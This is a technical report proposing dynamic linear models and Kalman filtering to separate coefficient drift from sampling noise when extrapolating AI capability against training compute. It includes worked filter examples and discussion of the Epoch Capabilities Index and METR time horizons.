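# Dynamic linear models for extrapolating AI scaling trends: telling coefficient drift from sampling noise

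## The forecasting problem and the sources of uncertainty

A dynamic linear model is a regression with normally distributed errors whose coefficients change over time according to a specified random process. Statisticians use one when they want to extend a trend but doubt that its level and slope will stay the same. That doubt arises in forecasting artificial intelligence, where many forecasts extend a scaling relation, a fitted link between training computation and model performance, to models that nobody has built yet. If the next model scores well above the extended line, the cause may be sampling noise around a relation that still holds, or drift in the relation itself. A forecaster who confuses the two will either adjust the trend to fit outliers or keep using a relation that no longer holds.

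### From compute to a straight line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *AI in 2030*, a set of trend extrapolations by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Quantities that grow by multiplication are easier to handle as logarithms, so analysts plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step is a tenfold increase.

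The best-known early scaling relations for language models predicted loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues, found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data or the compute, so long as the other inputs are not the bottleneck. With compute C, a power law with a floor reads

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

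where L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it falls. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(L − L∞) = log A − α log C

which is a straight line in log C with slope −α. The slope is usually shallow. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would still leave about 60% of it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating such a law as a local empirical model, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

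### One recipe, or a whole industry

Within a single company, the method is fairly well controlled. A developer trains a series of small pilot models with the same architecture, data and optimiser, fits the curve, and uses it to predict the loss of a much larger run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the usual checks, which are leaving some pilot scales out of the fit, repeating runs with different random seeds, and looking for a trend in the residuals that would indicate a changing slope or floor. Even here, a change in optimisation or in the data can change the curve itself.

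Public forecasts of AI capability have no such control, because their data points are competing companies' finished products, which differ in architecture, training data and further training after the main run. The outcome is also different, because forecasters care about what a model can do and so use benchmark scores or a scale that analysts build from them. Two such scales recur in this literature. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The time horizon, from the research non-profit METR, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes with a given success rate.

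Most published trends on these scales measure capability against time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, regressed the logarithm of the time horizon on release date and found a doubling every 207 days. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the work behind the ECI, found that the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale. A slope against time combines growth in compute with improvement in methods at a given level of compute. Plotting capability against compute would separate them, but the data are sparse. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon.

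### What an ordinary regression band contains

A straight-line trend has the form y = a + b × x + e, where y is the capability score, x is the logarithm of compute, and e is a particular model's distance from the line. Least squares estimates a and b. A prediction band around the extended line includes scatter, the typical size of e, because the next model will miss the line much as earlier ones did. It also includes estimation error, because a different sample of models would have given slightly different estimates of a and b.

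A small error in the estimated slope has little effect on predictions near the middle of the data, but the effect grows with distance and becomes considerable far beyond the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* makes the same point about the exponent of a loss curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works out how an error in one measured loss affects the extrapolated loss. The effect depends on how far that measurement lies from the centre of the data and on the length of the extrapolation.

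Suppose 16 models are evenly spaced on a log scale across a thousandfold range of compute, and their scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a model with 100 times the compute of the largest, the estimation error has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, and the total forecast error, which includes scatter, has a standard deviation of 4.2. With 64 models over the same range, these fall to 1.5 and 3.4 points, but adding more models cannot reduce the total below 3 points because the scatter remains.

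The analysis so far assumes that a and b are fixed but not known exactly. Suppose instead that training methods change after the last observation, so that each further tenfold increase in compute adds two more points than before. The new model then lands four points above the line. Neither band allows for this, and the band from 64 models is more misleading because it is narrower. Coefficient changes before the last observation do inflate the residuals, but the regression treats them as independent scatter from one model to the next. In fact, a change in a coefficient persists, and its effect on the forecast builds up.

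Published bands often don't include even the two standard sources of uncertainty. Many are made by bootstrapping, in which the analyst refits the line to many random resamples of the data and reports the spread of the results. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this captures the spread of the fit but leaves out the spread of a new observation around it. The band also depends on what the analyst resamples, so two studies that fit a straight line to METR's horizons report bands that measure different quantities. Kwa and colleagues resample task families, tasks and runs, so their interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, mostly reflects measurement uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of software economics, resamples the models, so its bands reflect variation across the selected models but leave out uncertainty in the task sample.

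### Six causes of forecast spread

Capability scores have measurement error because they are estimated from a finite set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. All models share part of this error, since a task sample that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any one model.

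**Differences between models.** Two models with the same training compute can differ in real capability because their makers used it differently. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) built 95% prediction intervals for benchmark scores across model families and found that their width came mainly from the spread of scores around the fitted relation and less from estimation error. That spread also includes some measurement error. Real differences between models and measurement error together make up the observation variance, which is the variance of a single score around the current relation.

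**Estimation error** is the uncertainty in a and b that comes from having few, noisy data points. From here on, "sampling noise" means observation variance plus estimation error, assuming the coefficients are fixed.

**Future drift of the coefficients.** Kwa and colleagues estimated when a model would reach a one-month time horizon and got an 80% interval about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. Extrapolating only the faster 2024–2025 trend would have moved the date to around 2027, a shift about as large as the whole interval. Their sensitivity analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which they describe in the caption as "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

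**Uncertain future compute.** Using the relation between compute and capability to forecast capability at a given date also requires a forecast of compute at that date. Epoch AI's range for compute growth is fourfold to fivefold a year. Over five years, those rates give increases of 1,024-fold and 3,125-fold, which differ by a factor of about three. Growth could also leave this range, and Epoch AI names investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research as the most credible reasons it might.

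**The model form may be wrong.** The true relation may not be linear, even with coefficients that drift. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth shapes to METR's task results. All four fit the existing data about equally well, but their forecasts differed. For the date when the time horizon passes 125 years of human work, the straight line gave a 95% interval from June 2031 to October 2033 and the quadratic gave one from July 2028 to March 2032, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reached that level. A wrong model form is hard to distinguish from drift, because a line whose slope gradually increases and a fixed curve that bends upward can pass through the same points.

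### Why the split matters

The six causes of uncertainty need different remedies, so someone who knows only the total width of a forecast band cannot tell which remedy to use.

| Cause | In an ordinary prediction band? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Only the part that varies from model to model | More tasks, more runs per task |
| Differences between models | Yes, as scatter | Extra information about the new model |
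| Estimation error | Yes | More models, above all at the ends of the compute range |
| Future drift | No | A shorter forecast, frequent updating |
| Future compute | No | Forecasting for a stated compute instead of a date |
| Wrong model form | No | Tests on later models, a longer record |

Some of these remedies reduce only part of the uncertainty. Running the same tasks again averages out the luck of individual attempts, but it does not make an unrepresentative task set representative. Costa found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit came from a single METR programme, and warned that these are not independent replications. Adding more models makes the estimate of the average relation more precise, but does not reduce how far the next model is likely to fall from that average.

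A forecaster can use a longer record to estimate how fast the coefficients have drifted in the past, and so how much future drift to allow for, but not to tell which way they will move next. If most of a forecast's spread comes from measurement noise, it makes sense for a government agency or a company to pay for more evaluations before it decides. If most of the spread comes from drift, it would do better to plan for revising the decision. After a surprising new score, a forecaster who thinks drift is small relative to measurement noise should leave the trend line nearly where it was, while one who thinks drift is relatively large should move it. In a dynamic linear model, the Kalman filter, a step-by-step updating calculation, determines how far to move it.

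### What forecasters do now

Forecasters usually fit fixed curves by date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is among the more careful examples. It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four capability measures by unweighted least squares, and compares how well they predict later models. On three of the four measures, two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before they answer) and one for the rest, with the reasoning line roughly two to three times as steep. This is good evidence that a single fixed line had failed. But the second line was fitted to data that already contained the change, and the method gives no probability of another such change. RAND's survey of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,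 2026), notes that trend extrapolation in general "assumes continuity".

Bayesian methods have entered the field at two other points, one of which is the capability scale. Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each AI model now has a 90% credible interval, and the calculation makes no assumption about how capability relates to compute or release date. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons with more flexible models and likewise uses release dates only for plotting. Such work improves the data points and their error bars, but the trend through them still has to be estimated in a second step.

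*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on a very large number of artificial scaling curves, some with sudden breaks. Given the beginning of a curve, the network returns a probability distribution for the rest. This comes closer to the problem of a changing relation than any fixed curve does. However, if a training curve is falling where the observed data stop, it has no further breaks, because the researchers judged unforeseen breaks too hard to predict and feared "excessive uncertainties". A capability forecaster needs to allow for such breaks.

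Other fields routinely use regressions whose coefficients change over time. *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis* (2019) applies them to geodetic and environmental records, and notes that they can handle missing values, uneven time spacing and observations of varying accuracy, all of which occur in AI capability data. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) uses a Kalman filter to update regression coefficients that would otherwise go out of date. In economics, however, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Koop and Korobilis got their best inflation forecasts by letting the choice of predictors change as well as the coefficients, which outperformed the usual models in which only the coefficients vary.

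Searches of preprints and the web up to December 2026 found no published dynamic linear model fitted jointly to AI training compute and capability, so this report describes a proposed use of an established method. The most similar model found comes from education. *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)* (2025) uses students' test answers to estimate their ability over time. It splits ability into a trend common to the cohort and each student's own deviation, and lets both change at separately estimated rates. However, it tracks changes in ability itself and has no input like compute whose effect on ability could change.

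## How a dynamic linear model follows a moving relation

Two equations define a dynamic linear model. The observation equation links each score to the line as it stands on the release date:

y(t) = F(t)'θ(t) + v(t), with v(t) ~ N(0, V)

The state equation describes how the line moves from one date to the next:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) + w(t), with w(t) ~ N(0, W)

y(t) is the capability score of a model released at date t, and the state θ(t) is a column vector of the level and the slope. F(t) is a column vector of the number 1 and x(t), the base-10 logarithm of the model's training compute minus a chosen origin. The prime turns F into a row, so F'θ is level + slope × x. If the origin is 10^25 operations, a model trained with 10^26 operations has x = 1, and the level is the expected score at 10^25 operations. N(0, V) denotes a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V, which is one number for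 a single score. W is a two-by-two matrix with the drift variances of the level and the slope on its diagonal and their covariance off the diagonal.

The model assumes that v and w are independent of each other and from date to date. An observation error v affects only one score. A change w stays in the coefficients permanently, and later changes add to it, so after n steps the difference between a coefficient and its starting value has variance n × W. The changes have mean zero, so today's slope is the best forecast of tomorrow's. A slope that follows a trend or jumps needs a different state equation.

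The estimated slope can drift even when training methods stay the same. The drift may come from a curved relation, and Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli note in *Dynamic Linear Models with R* (2007) that moving coefficients can also compensate for a variable missing from the regression.

Political scientists have used the same two equations on a record about as short as the AI one. In *A Dynamic Linear Modeling Approach to Public Policy Change*, Loftis and Mortensen fitted them to yearly changes in US defence spending, with 54 observations in their main model. They also revisited an earlier study that had treated Vietnam, the Gulf War and the Reagan build-up as separate periods. In their version, one variable covers all three, and its coefficient can change over time. The analyst doesn't have to decide beforehand where one era ends and the next begins, which is necessary when fitting separate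 lines to reasoning models and other models.

### One step of the Kalman filter

The state can't be observed directly, so the Kalman filter estimates it from the scores so far, as a normal distribution with mean m and variance C. (C stood for compute in the loss formula; from here on it is the estimation uncertainty.) The analyst supplies a prior, which is a starting mean and variance, and the filter then processes each new score in five steps.

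1. Predict the state. Its mean stays at m(t−1), because the drift has no direction, and its variance grows to R = C(t−1) + W.
2. Predict the score. The forecast is f = F'm(t−1), with variance Q = F'RF + V.
3. Take the error, e = y − f.
4. Compute the gain, K = RF/Q.
5. Update. The new mean is m(t) = m(t−1) + Ke, and the new variance is C(t) = R − KQK'.

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose an analyst knows that the level is exactly 140 and is unsure only of the slope β. Then score = 140 + βx + noise, where x is the number of tenfold increases in compute. The prior for β has mean 10 and variance 4, the drift variance W is 1, and the observation variance V is 9. A new model with x = 1 scores 157.

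| Step | W = 1 | W = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance of the slope, R | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 |
| Forecast score, f | 150 | 150 |
| Forecast variance, Q | 5 + 9 = 14 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Error, e | 7 | 7 |
| Gain, K | 5/14 = 0.357 | 4/13 = 0.308 |
| New mean of the slope | 12.5 | 12.15 |
| New variance of the slope, C | 3.21 | 2.77 |

The gain is the share of the forecast variance that comes from uncertainty about the slope. Of the seven-point forecast error, the filter adds 2.5 to the slope and treats 4.5 as noise. The same update can be written as a weighted average, as Lopes (2026) does in *Dynamic model*. The new score alone implies a slope of 17, so the updated slope is 0.643 × 10 + 0.357 × 17 = 12.5. A larger drift variance W raises the weight on the new score, and a larger observation variance V lowers it. Over a long record, how closely the estimate follows the data therefore depends on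 their ratio, the signal-to-noise ratio q = W/V, which is 1/9 in this example.

A model further out on the compute axis gives more information about the slope. If the new model had been at x = 2 and had again beaten its forecast by seven points, Q would have been 4 × 5 + 9 = 29 and the gain 10/29. The slope would have moved by a similar amount, 2.4, but its variance would have fallen to 1.55, because a given error in the score causes half as large an error in the slope at x = 2 as at x = 1.

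In these formulas, the scores affect the mean but not the variance, as Soyer (2016) notes in *Kalman Filtering and Sequential Bayesian Analysis*. If the new model had scored 177 instead of 157, the slope would have jumped to 19.6, but C would still have been 3.21. A shock of three or more standard deviations should make a forecaster doubt the assumed variances, yet the filter's variance stays the same, and a single score can move the mean by any amount. Soyer describes two partial remedies. The analyst can treat V as unknown and estimate it along the way, so that large errors widen the bands. The analyst can also use heavier-tailed errors in both equations, which makes the variance grow after a large miss but leaves the formula for the mean unchanged.

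### Level and slope together

When both coefficients are unknown, the filter also has to divide the forecast error between them. Suppose the level and the slope each have a predicted variance of 5, the two are uncorrelated, and the model at x = 1 again scores seven points above its forecast. Then Q is 5 + 5 + 9 = 19, each coefficient has a gain of 5/19, and each rises by 1.84. The filter treats the remaining 3.3 points as noise.

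Afterwards, the level and slope estimates are negatively correlated, here at about −0.36. A score at x = 1 depends on the sum of level and slope, so if the true level is higher than its estimate, the true slope is probably lower than its estimate. A later model with very different compute helps to separate the two. Until then, how the update divides a forecast error between level and slope depends heavily on the variances the analyst supplied, including W.

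Rounding errors in the recursion can produce impossible results, such as negative variances. Petris and colleagues' R software avoids most of these problems by updating a factored form of the variance matrix.

### What zero drift gives back

When W is zero, the filter reproduces ordinary regression. This is easiest to see in terms of precision, the inverse of variance. For the one-slope example without drift, each update reduces to

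1/C(t) = 1/C(t−1) + x²/V

so every score adds its information to the total and none of it ever fades. Pollock (2005), in *Recursive Estimation in Econometrics*, carries out the same algebra for any number of coefficients. The accumulated sum is the matrix that appears in the ordinary least-squares formula, and with a very vague prior the last estimate is the least-squares estimate from the whole sample. A fixed relation is therefore a special case of the dynamic model, and an analyst can compare the two by changing one setting.

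With drift, old information loses value as the coefficients move away from where they were. If the example goes on with one new score per step, always at x = 1, then C without drift falls from 2.77 to 2.12 to 1.71, reaches 0.73 after ten scores, and heads for zero. With W = 1 it falls from 3.21 to 2.87 to 2.71 and never goes below 2.54. McCulloch (2024), in *Adaptive Least Squares*, expresses this floor as an effective sample size. For a single drifting coefficient of this kind, the effective number of observations cannot exceed

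1/2 + √(1/4 + 1/q)

which for q = 1/9 is about 3.5. However long the record becomes, it determines today's slope no better than three or four scores would determine a slope that never moved. This puts a limit on what more data can do for a forecaster who believes in substantial drift.

The recursion for fixed coefficients is much older than the one for moving coefficients. Pollock traces it to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who showed in the 1820s how to update least-squares estimates when one more equation arrives, and to Robin Plackett, who rediscovered it in 1950. The engineer Rudolf Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, derived a recursion for a state that changes over time, apparently without knowing of either man's work. Jeff Harrison and Colin Stevens brought the method into Bayesian forecasting in 1976 and pointed out that it covers regression with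 moving coefficients. West and Harrison developed the theory in their textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models*. Economists were slower to adopt the method, and Pollock suggests that this was because they were reluctant to let coefficients vary over time and tended to assume that relations break at identifiable points instead of changing gradually.

### Filtering and smoothing

The filter's estimate for a given date uses only the scores available by then. A second calculation, the smoother, runs backwards from the end of the record and revises each earlier estimate in the light of what came later. With the state equation used here, and for a single coefficient, the smoothed mean is

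s(t) = m(t) + [C(t)/R(t+1)] × [s(t+1) − m(t)]

where R(t+1) is the predicted variance for the next date. To continue the example, suppose the next model also has x = 1 but scores only 148, against a forecast of 152.5. The filter lowers the slope from 12.5 to 11.06. The smoother then goes back to the earlier date and revises the slope there from 12.5 to 11.41, with a variance of 2.43 in place of 3.21. In hindsight, more of the first surprise was probably noise.

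Smoothing can give much more precise estimates than filtering. Petris and colleagues fitted a drifting level to 100 yearly measurements of the river Nile, from 1871 to 1970. The filtered variance of the level was 4,031 after both 50 and 100 years, because it had already reached its minimum. The smoothed variance at year 50 was 2,326. At the last date of any record, filtering and smoothing give the same result because there are no later data.

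The smoother is the better tool for reconstructing the history of the scaling relation, such as when its slope rose and by how much. Forecasts, and any test of how well the model would have forecast, require the filter, because a smoothed slope for early 2024 is estimated using scores from 2025 and 2026. A backtest that used that slope would make the method look better than it was.

### Release dates, batches and error bars

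To handle uneven release dates, simultaneous releases and scores of varying accuracy, the analyst has to set W and V with care.

The changes in a random walk are independent, so their variances add, and the drift variance between two dates is proportional to the time between them. If W is 1 per quarter, the drift variance is 3 for models released nine months apart and about 0.15 for models released two weeks apart. In the worked example, a nine-month gap would have made R equal to 7 and the gain 0.44, because the old slope is a less reliable estimate of the current one after a longer gap. Applying the same W between every pair of consecutive releases instead assumes that the relation drifts faster when companies release more models, which might be true but is a different hypothesis from drift over time.

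When several models come out on one date, y becomes a column of scores, F gets one entry per model, and V becomes a matrix. If the errors are independent, the analyst can process the scores one at a time, adding W only before the first, and get the same answer. If a second model with x = 1 had come out on the same day as the one that scored 157, and had scored 151, the slope estimate would be 12.1 whichever score was processed first.

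If two models' scores on that date share an error, for instance because one evaluator ran both through the same faulty setup, V should include the covariance between their errors. Without it, the filter treats one mistake as two independent pieces of evidence that the line has moved. An unusually easy task set that raises every score at every date is harder to deal with. The observation equation allows only for errors that don't carry over from one date to the next, so this error ends up in the estimate of the level.

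V can also differ from one score to the next. Evaluators often report the part that comes from measurement error, but the analyst has to estimate the part that comes from differences between models. If the score of 157 had come from a short, noisy evaluation with V = 25, the gain would have been 5/30 and the slope would have moved only to 11.17, with a variance of 4.17. An ordinary regression can weight observations in the same way, but in the dynamic model the weights also affect how quickly the line moves. A forecaster who understates V will therefore mistake measurement error for drift.

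### The discount factor

W is the hardest input to specify, because few people have a feeling for the variance of a change in a slope. Mike West, Harrison and Helio Migon proposed a shortcut in 1985. Instead of stating W, the analyst states what fraction of the existing information about the coefficients survives each step. This fraction is the discount factor δ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The predicted variance is then R = C/δ, which is the same as setting

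W = ((1 − δ)/δ) × C

with C taken from the previous step. In the worked example δ = 0.8 gives R = 4/0.8 = 5, the same as W = 1. A discount factor of 1 means no drift. The method is still in regular use: *exdqlm* (2026), a software package for forecasting the quantiles of a series, sets its drift variances this way and recommends choosing δ by the quality of the resulting forecasts.

Dividing the variance by δ multiplies the precision by δ, so a score from k steps ago keeps a weight of δ^k relative to the newest one. The weights of a long record add up to 1/(1 − δ), a measure of effective memory. Catania and Nonejad (2016) note in *Dynamic Model Averaging for Practitioners in Economics and Finance* that an observation 20 periods old keeps roughly 80% of its weight at δ = 0.99 and about 35% at δ = 0.95. The last column below gives the signal-to-noise ratio at which a filter eventually settles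 when it receives one score per step, all at x = 1.

| δ | Effective memory, in steps | Weight after 20 steps | Long-run W/V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 36% | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 12% | 0.011 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |

Petris and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.99 as the usual range for the discount factor. How much memory a given factor implies depends on the length of a time step. With quarterly steps, 0.95 gives a memory of five years and 0.8 a memory of fifteen months. The analyst should also discount once per time step, not once per model, or a day with six releases will discount the past as much as six quarters would. Catania and Nonejad report that when Koop and Korobilis forecast inflation with four discount factors between 0.95 and 1, the forecasts differed considerably.

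In longer forecasts the formula needs a correction. If the analyst repeats the discounting for each future step, the variance after k steps is C/δ^k, which grows exponentially. *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, shows that this contradicts the model's state equation, under which the variance grows by W at each step. Analysts therefore usually compute W once, for the first step ahead, and hold it fixed, so that the variance of the coefficients after k steps is C + kW. In the example, after the first update, C is 3.21 and δ = 0.8 gives W = 0.80. Eight steps ahead, the variance is 9.6 with W held fixed and 19.2 with repeated discounting. Twenty steps ahead, the figures are 19 and 279. The same rule makes sense for a long gap between releases, since the absence of new scores is no reason to think that the relation has begun to move faster.

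The discount factor has a more serious drawback for separating drift from noise: it makes the assumed speed of the coefficients depend on how precisely the analyst knows them. If evaluators publish a batch of precise new scores, C falls, and the assumed drift variance falls with it, even though AI training has not become more stable. In the running example, δ = 0.8 starts with W = 1, but W declines to 0.45 as scores accumulate. McCulloch's method corrects for part of this by setting W to q × N × C, where N is the effective sample size. N grows as C shrinks, and when there is only one drifting level, the product stays constant. The dependence may not matter to a forecaster who only wants a line that adapts at a sensible speed. But anyone who intends to report a drift variance as a finding about AI progress should state W directly, or at least check that the result holds when W is constant.

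### Where the compute axis begins

The choice of origin for the x-axis can change a dynamic linear model's forecasts, because analysts commonly assume that the level and the slope drift independently, and this can be true at only one origin. In an ordinary regression, moving the origin changes the intercept but not the fitted line or its forecasts.

Suppose the origin moves by d units of log compute, so that the new x is the old x minus d. The slope stays the same, but the level is now the expected score at a different point on the axis:

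new level = old level + d × slope

Any change in the slope now also moves the level. If the old level and slope drifted independently with variances W_L and W_S, the drift of the new level has variance W_L + d²W_S and covariance dW_S with the drift of the slope. For example, if W_L = W_S = 1 with the origin at 10^25 operations, moving the origin down to 10^22 makes d = −3. The level's drift then has variance 10 and covariance −3 with the slope's drift, a correlation of −0.95. Converting the variances this way leaves the model and its forecasts unchanged.

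An analyst who puts the origin at 10^22 from the start and enters independent drifts with variance 1 each has a different model. One step of drift adds W_L + x²W_S to the variance of a forecast score. For a model with 10^27 operations, x is 2 when the origin is 10^25, so the drift adds 1 + 4 = 5. When the origin is 10^22, x is 5 and the drift adds 1 + 25 = 26. The two analysts would therefore report very different amounts of drift at the frontier, even though they entered the same drift variances.

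Under independence, the origin sets the pivot, which is the amount of compute at which the expected score moves least. The analyst should therefore choose the origin based on how they expect training methods to change. If new methods raise the scores of small and large models equally, only the level drifts, W_S is zero and the origin doesn't matter. If they mostly help very large runs, small models' scores hardly move and the pivot is at low compute. Placing the origin near the current frontier implies that the relation is most stable there, which is a strong assumption that an analyst may make without noticing. An origin placed there also becomes outdated, because at the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates, the frontier moves 0.6 to 0.7 units a year and is more than three units away after five years.

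McCulloch objects to independent drift in general. He argues that when a slope changes, the intercept should ordinarily change to compensate, and that a regression should give equivalent results whatever units and origins are chosen. A drift matrix proportional to C satisfies this requirement because C changes with the origin in the way W has to. This is the best argument for a single discount factor, but it has to be weighed against the way discounting conflates drift with uncertainty about the coefficients.

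The advantage disappears when the analyst discounts the level and the slope separately, as *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) does for the components of its models. Separate factors are attractive here because the level may well drift faster than the slope. But they inflate the two variances without changing the covariance, which amounts to assuming that the level and slope drift independently at whatever origin the analyst is using.

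The remaining option is to estimate the covariance term in W separately, which adds a third unknown number. This works only if the models differ enough in compute. *Discounting* gives the extreme case, in which every model has x = 1. A rise in the level with an equal fall in the slope would then leave all the scores unchanged, so adding any amount of such movement to W would change forecasts for larger models but not forecasts at that level of compute. When the range of compute is narrow, an analyst can do little better than state the origin, try two or three others, and report how far the forecast bands move.

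## Assembling capability scores, their errors and compute records

For each AI model, the Kalman filter takes a capability score, the variance of that score around the scaling relation, and the model's training compute. Public sources give a score for most important models, but they give only part of the variance and very few compute figures for the newest leading models. These gaps matter for telling drift from noise because the fitted line can move when evaluators change how they measure or companies stop disclosing compute, even if AI training has stayed the same.

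### Choosing an outcome

Loss is the cleanest outcome to track within one company, but it is poorly suited to public forecasts. Loss figures are comparable only if developers measure them on the same text and adjust for differences in tokenization. Companies seldom publish such figures for their leading models, and a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

A single benchmark is closer to what forecasters care about, but it works only over a limited range. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually saturate, with top models scoring near the maximum, after one to three years. In a dynamic linear model, saturation looks like drift in the slope. Suppose capability rises by a steady 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve in capability. On one fairly steep curve, the score rises at a rate of 52 percentage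 points per tenfold increase in compute when it is at 50%, but only 10 when it is at 95%. The filter's estimate of the slope would fall by four-fifths. Taking the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), straightens the curve but magnifies errors near the ceiling. A rise from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% changes them by 0.70.

METR's time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but in practice the longest task in the set limits the horizons it can measure. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR (2026) had to build longer ones for the revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. The problem has since returned. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

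The horizon is also noisy. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon spans 3.5 doublings, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points, so this error is equivalent to about 4 or 5 points. The standard deviation of the same model's ECI is only about 1.4 points. This comparison makes the ECI look somewhat more precise than it usually is, because Opus 4.5 scores almost the same as one of the two models that fix the scale, and intervals are narrowest there.

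Ho and colleagues checked how well their capability estimates predict METR's horizons. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models that have both, and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85). Using the log-odds of scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

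The ECI is therefore the better default for a dynamic linear model, with the log horizon as a separate second analysis. If the relation seems to move on only one scale, the choice of scale is the first explanation to consider. Movement on both scales is stronger evidence of real drift, but not conclusive, because developers can optimise their models for the kinds of test behind both measures.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

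The index rests on a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

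These curves also determine how much a benchmark score reveals about capability. Epoch AI assumes that a score p has a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the benchmark's own noise level at a score of 50%. Dividing by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate error in capability for an analyst who has only that one score:

2σ / (slope × √(p(1 − p)))

With σ at 0.1, an ARC-AGI score of 50% gives an estimate of a model's ECI with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The standard deviation rises to 4.4 points at a score of 95%. For WeirdML, it is 5.0 points at best. A precise estimate therefore needs several benchmarks of suitable difficulty, and Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

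The analyst knows none of the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so they must all be estimated together. Ho and colleagues originally fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by least squares. The Bayesian version that replaced this in November 2026 gives a joint probability distribution for all the unknowns. Each published ECI is the mean of a model's distribution, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) lists the benefits as better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison between models.

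Two features of the new fit suit a dynamic linear model. The fit doesn't use compute or release dates, so it doesn't build in the relation the forecaster wants to estimate. It also starts from flat priors for capability, so each AI model's interval depends almost entirely on the test results. If Epoch AI had pulled each estimate towards a trend, the filter would do so a second time.

The method assumes that all benchmarks share the same logistic shape and differ only in position and steepness. The claim that 10 ECI points mean the same gain anywhere on the scale depends on that assumption. A different shape would stretch the scale in some places and shrink it in others, which could turn a straight line against log compute into a curve.

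Epoch AI models benchmark scores with a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so the fit first changes a score of 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. The table shows how that can happen when a model gets everything right on a benchmark with σ = 0.1. The last column gives the strength of the evidence that the model's expected score is 98% rather than 95%.

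| Treatment of the perfect score | Evidence for 98% over 95% |
|---|---|
| Clip to 99% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Clip to 99.9% (Epoch AI's choice) | 7.6 to 1 |
| Clip to 99.99% | 40 to 1 |
| No clipping, count 30 correct answers out of 30 | 2.5 to 1 |

A tighter clip raises the estimated capability of a model with perfect scores. The strongest models get most of the perfect scores on any benchmark, so the choice of clipping value mainly affects the end of the record, which the filter relies on to estimate the current slope. An analyst should rerun the index with at least two other clipping values and check whether the estimated drift persists.

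### From an interval to a variance

A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The measurement variance is therefore

(width of the interval / 3.29)²

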